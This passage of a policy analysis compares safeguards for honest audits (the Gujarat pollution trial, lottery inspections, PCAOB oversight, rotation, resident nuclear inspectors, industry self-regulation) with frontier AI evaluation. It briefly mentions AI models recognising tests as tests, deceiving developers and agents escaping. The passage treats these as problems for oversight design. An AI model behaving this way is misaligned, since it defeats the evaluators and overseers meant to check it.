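For *rewritten criteria*, the most revealing detail is the date. A developer that relaxes a limit a year before any model comes near it has probably reconsidered the limit, but if it does so a week before a new model would have failed, readers should assume that the release date influenced the change. To tell these cases apart, readers need every earlier version of the policy and the test results that the developer had at the time. Anthropic keeps the old versions of its policy online, but only someone inside the company can see which results it had when it made each change.

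## Which safeguards keep audits honest when firms compete?

Changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditor can improve audits that have become routine. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which researchers compared pollution auditors' reports with independent measurements.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to send the state's pollution control board a yearly environmental audit. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a certificate from the board, which they could lose for a false report (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). A plant that sent no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

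However, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have taken all the required measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers and the board made four changes:

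- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditor's readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

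Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. For nearly three-quarters of plants, auditors had reported readings just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting better auditors.

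The plants also polluted less, by 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network the team belongs to. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The board saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little reason to spend money on cleaning up. The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated effect shrank by a third to a half.

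Every plant in the new system got all the reforms together, so the trial cannot show which ones worked. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. A better-paid auditor who faced no back-checks could still invent the readings. Back-checks would do less if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would attract customers. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

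The evidence for two of the parts, the bonuses and the back-checks, is weaker. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, but only in the new system. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system plants after the colleges began back-checking there, although Duflo and colleagues call this result tentative. It is plausible, because an auditor who invented ten readings faced an 89% chance that a college would check at least one of them.

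The new system paid auditors nearly twice the old fee, and the back-checks cost extra. Some false reporting also continued. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

In 2015 the board extended random assignment to the whole state, using software so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits which plant. Plants pay a fixed fee. In August 2025 the national Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued audit rules for all of India that also require random assignment. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause lets auditors take assignments from a project's owner, which seems to contradict random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

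### Inspections by lottery

Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits in advance. Workplace inspections in California were less predictable, because from 1996 to 2006 the state's safety agency chose some employers in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar ones in the same industries and regions.

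In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspected firms later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years. The inspected firms were no more likely to close and showed no sign of cutting jobs. Their sales did not measurably fall, although the data could not rule out a drop of up to 8%.

Levine called the study a randomised trial, but a Department of Labor review with the same title rated its evidence only "moderate", because the researchers did not know which firms had lost the lottery and had to pick similar firms for comparison. A later study of a federal lottery avoided this problem and covered 13,251 workplaces. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, serious injuries fell by 4% at the workplaces that inspectors visited, which just missed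 the usual standard for ruling out chance. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) give a figure of 9% over five years in the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. The 4% figure does not adjust for the fact that inspectors also visited a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery. Inspections therefore probably prevent injuries, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

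A federal inspection cost the agency about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per serious injury prevented on the higher estimate of its effect and $4,250 on the lower one. These inspectors face little commercial pressure because the government employs them and an employer cannot ask for a different one. Selection by lottery also implies no accusation, so it avoids the awkwardness of a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty.

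The main weakness is that visits are rare. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) points out that the federal safety agency and its state partners can visit fewer than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they are responsible for. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the federal agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending its inspectors where they would do the most good. But a firm that knows how an agency picks its targets can try to avoid being picked, so some visits should remain random.

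### Inspecting the auditors

Until 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review around the time Andersen's client Enron was collapsing. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work, and can fine or bar them. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

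Listed companies fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so neither an auditor nor its client can punish the board by taking its business elsewhere. The board's budget is roughly $400 million a year. Its inspectors mostly re-examine the files of selected audits rather than repeat the whole audit, so their work is a weaker back-check than the fresh measurements in Gujarat.

The board began inspecting different auditors at different times, so researchers can compare companies before and after their auditors came under inspection. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once oversight had begun. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more, but it doesn't show that the figures were more accurate. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in countries that admitted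 American inspectors with auditors in countries that refused. Auditors in the countries that admitted inspectors were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

PCAOB inspections have clearly not become a formality after 20 years. In 2022, inspectors reported serious deficiencies in about 40% of the audits they examined. The figure for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors concentrate on risky ones.

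The worst failure of this oversight began in 2015, when the accounting firm KPMG started hiring staff from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and obtaining secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff then reviewed the work on those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams. Companies also still choose and pay their own auditors, so oversight has not removed the original conflict of interest.

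### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Requiring companies to change audit firms regularly stops an auditor from treating one client as a permanent source of income. In 2002 three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission urged Congress to adopt such a rule. Congress required only that the partner in charge of an audit change every five years. The European Union now requires a change of firm, normally after ten years, although member states can allow up to 20 if the company invites competing bids.

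Changing auditors has had mixed results because a new auditor is more independent but knows less about the client. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s. Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that new auditors there spent about 17% more hours than normal on the first audit, yet the quality of the audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change. But in the factory study described earlier, teams with a returning member reported 4% fewer violations. Replacing some members of a team each year might bring in new auditors while keeping some who understand the client.

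Gujarat's old system shows that rotating auditors is not enough by itself. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still common. Each new firm, like the one before it, needed the plant's approval to get the job.

Cooling-off periods are meant to keep auditors from favoring a company they hope to work for. Jess Cornaggia and colleagues (2016) found that credit analysts who later moved to a company they had rated tended to inflate its ratings before they left. American law makes a company wait a year before hiring a member of its audit team as a senior financial officer. Longer waits would probably reduce the temptation further, but they would also make auditing a less attractive career in a field already short of people.

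### Inspectors who never leave

Some regulators station inspectors on site permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, normally with at least two inspectors at each site. They can enter the control room at any hour, read maintenance records and attend daily meetings. The NRC employs them, and operators cover the cost through compulsory fees. To limit familiarity, the NRC normally requires inspectors to leave a site after seven years.

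In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through most of the reactor's steel lid. Only a lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the pressurised water. The corrosion had developed for years while resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worked at the plant. In late 2001 the NRC suspected cracks and wanted the reactor shut for an inspection by the end of the year, but it let the operator wait until February. The NRC's own inspector general concluded that a wish to save the operator money had strongly influenced this decision. Rules about on-site inspectors could not have prevented this, because the commercial pressure affected decisions at the regulator's headquarters.

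The rules for meat are even stricter. An American slaughterhouse cannot operate without government inspectors, who examine every carcass and can stop the line. The government pays them for normal working hours. But inspectors cannot see bacteria on a carcass, and in 1993 hamburgers contaminated with a dangerous strain of *E. coli* killed four children as a result. At a Boar's Head plant in Virginia, inspectors recorded 69 violations in the year to August 2024. The plant kept running until late July, by which time health officials had linked its products to a listeria outbreak that eventually killed ten people.

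An embedded AI evaluator could fail by using tests that a model recognises as tests, or by reporting problems to people who do nothing about them. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with a closer counterpart to resident inspectors. Its inspectors would have continuing physical access to AI chips, at least until tamper-resistant features in the chips made some inspections unnecessary.

### Industries that police themselves

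After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the operators' chief executives at an annual meeting. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

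INPO cannot close a plant, but the NRC can. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. After the shutdown, INPO's president wrote a damning letter to the board of the plant's owner, and the top executives soon left.

Unplanned emergency shutdowns at US nuclear plants fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also tightening its rules at the time, so the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, deserves only part of the credit. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, called the operators "hostages of each other", because another serious accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power nationwide. They also had little reason to hide safety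 methods from one another, since most were regional monopolies and could pass the costs on to customers.

The chemical industry's self-policing was much weaker. Its American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. For more than a decade, the association did not require outside checks or expel companies that broke the codes.

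Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. Dirtier companies were more likely to join the industry's self-regulation programme, and members did not improve faster than other companies. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a separate study, they found that it greatly reduced accidents. A likely explanation is that an accident damages a company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

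A voluntary scheme can also look effective because of who joins it. Levine describes a federal programme whose members have far fewer injuries than other workplaces in their industry. Workplaces need a low injury rate to join and stay in, so the members' good record does not show that the programme made them safer. Similarly, a good safety record among AI developers that volunteer for audits would not show that the audits made them safer.

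AI companies share some of the nuclear operators' fear that a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all. But they compete for the same customers and staff, and sharing a safety method may reveal how a company trains its models. AI companies would probably need outside sanctions even more than the nuclear operators did.

### What AI has in 2026

The table compares these safeguards with the arrangements for frontier AI in December 2026. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading developers.

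| Safeguard | Status | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of evaluator | Absent | Developers choose their own evaluators |
| Payment from a neutral source | Partial | METR and Transluce take no fee; Anthropic pays Accenture |
| Back-checks | Absent | No second evaluator routinely repeats a sample of the first one's work |
| Bonuses for accuracy | Absent | Nothing comparable |
| Random inspections | Absent | Evaluators visit by agreement |
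| Public oversight of auditors | Absent | A bill in Congress would license some evaluators |
| Rotation and cooling-off | Absent | No common rule; OpenAI uses several evaluators |
| Resident inspectors | Partial | Embedded evaluators stay for weeks or months, on terms agreed with the developer |
| Industry body with sanctions | Absent | The Frontier Model Forum shares safety research but does not police its members |
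| Penalties after a bad finding | Present in the EU, partial elsewhere | EU and state laws provide for fines; the White House Accord does not |

The missing back-checks would be among the easiest safeguards to add, because developers could agree to them by contract without waiting for a law. They might even be more exact than in Gujarat, because a checkpoint stays the same and a second evaluator can confirm from its hash that it is testing the same model. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so two honest measurements can differ. Some parts of an AI audit are harder to repeat, such as interviews or a test of a monitoring system that the developer has since changed.

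### Few evaluators and few developers

Random assignment works best with a large pool of auditors. Gujarat's trial drew on a market of 42 audit firms in its first year. Only a handful of organisations can currently assess whether a frontier model deceives its developer, and conflicts of interest make the pool smaller. Suppose there are six, but two have business ties to the developer, one is busy with its main rival and another assessed it last year. Only two remain for the draw, so the developer has a good idea of who will be chosen.

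A shortage of auditors also weakens the threat of losing a licence. Gujarat's board could have expelled one bad audit firm and still had 41 left. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four large accounting firms were left to audit the world's biggest companies. In 2005 KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, and American prosecutors settled with the firm, partly because they feared an indictment would destroy it. An AI regulator with only three competent evaluators to choose from would face the same problem.

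Because there are few developers, it would be better for a second evaluator to repeat 20% of the findings in every audit than to repeat a random 20% of audits. If six developers each had one audit a year and each audit had a 20% chance of being repeated, there would be a 26% chance that none was repeated that year. Inspectors could similarly visit every large developer but choose at random which checkpoints, weeks and teams to examine.

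Six companies are too few for a convincing randomised trial, but evaluators could randomise within one company. For example, a developer could divide its saved training attempts into 200 batches and randomly assign half to evaluators it pays and half to evaluators with other funding. If the evaluators paid by the developer consistently found fewer problems, that would be direct evidence of bias, collected in weeks instead of years.

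### Pooled money and licensed auditors

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose the evaluators as well as pay them. Developers would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or between $10 million and $50 million for each of the top companies as of July 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid the competition-law problems that arise when rivals pool their money. It would set minimum standards for evaluators and rotate those who work with a single company. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference.

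This is close to the Gujarat system, but it lacks back-checks, which is an important difference. Koivula and Tlaie do mention the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person reviews the work. The fund could apply this by paying a second team to repeat part of each assessment.

The proposed contributions may be too small. Anthropic alone expects to spend about $200 million a year on its work with Accenture, four times the top contribution in the proposal. It would also be fairer to base the fee on total spending on computing than on capital spending, because a developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending.

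A more serious problem is that contributions to the fund would initially be voluntary. A company that disliked its assessments could stop paying, and with so few contributors, this would noticeably reduce the fund's budget. The PCAOB and the NRC avoid this problem because the law requires companies to pay. A voluntary fund could still be useful as a trial, especially if contributors committed several years of funding in advance.

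Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also recommend standard contract terms so that developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. The pending federal bill and the failed California bills take up parts of this idea.

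Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, but it does not make the others honest. The auditors in Gujarat were all certified when they were inventing readings. Credit-rating agencies were registered with the federal government before the financial crisis, and still had a reason to please the companies that paid them. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Legislators would probably repeat this mistake if they licensed AI auditors without changing who hires them.

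Strict licensing could also make the shortage worse. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest several tiers of certification, so that a small group specialising in biology, for example, could qualify for that subject without being able to audit a whole company.

### Do audits slow the careful firms most?

Voluntary audits probably slow careful developers most. If one developer gives evaluators 20 working days before each release and its rival gives them none, the careful developer loses four weeks on every release. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it weakened its promise to pause.

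Compulsory audits spread the delay more fairly. If both developers have to wait 20 days, neither gains from skipping the audit, and the one with fewer problems to fix can release its model first. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution most, which fits this pattern. The argument is weaker when a rival is in a country that requires no audits.

Compulsory audits can still penalise a developer for keeping good records. Levine notes that recorded injury rates at very large American factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Most of the increase came from more honest record-keeping. Similarly, a developer that logs every escape by an AI agent will look worse than one that barely monitors its agents. Regulators can reduce this problem by punishing a missing record more severely than a recorded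 incident.

The timing of the audit also matters. A factory inspector can come on any day of the year, but outside tests of AI models mostly happen in the last weeks before release, when delay hurts the developer most. Embedded evaluators can do much of the testing while the model is still in training and leave only the final checkpoint for the end. If that shortened the last stage from four weeks to one, a careful developer would lose three fewer weeks to a rival that skipped the audit.
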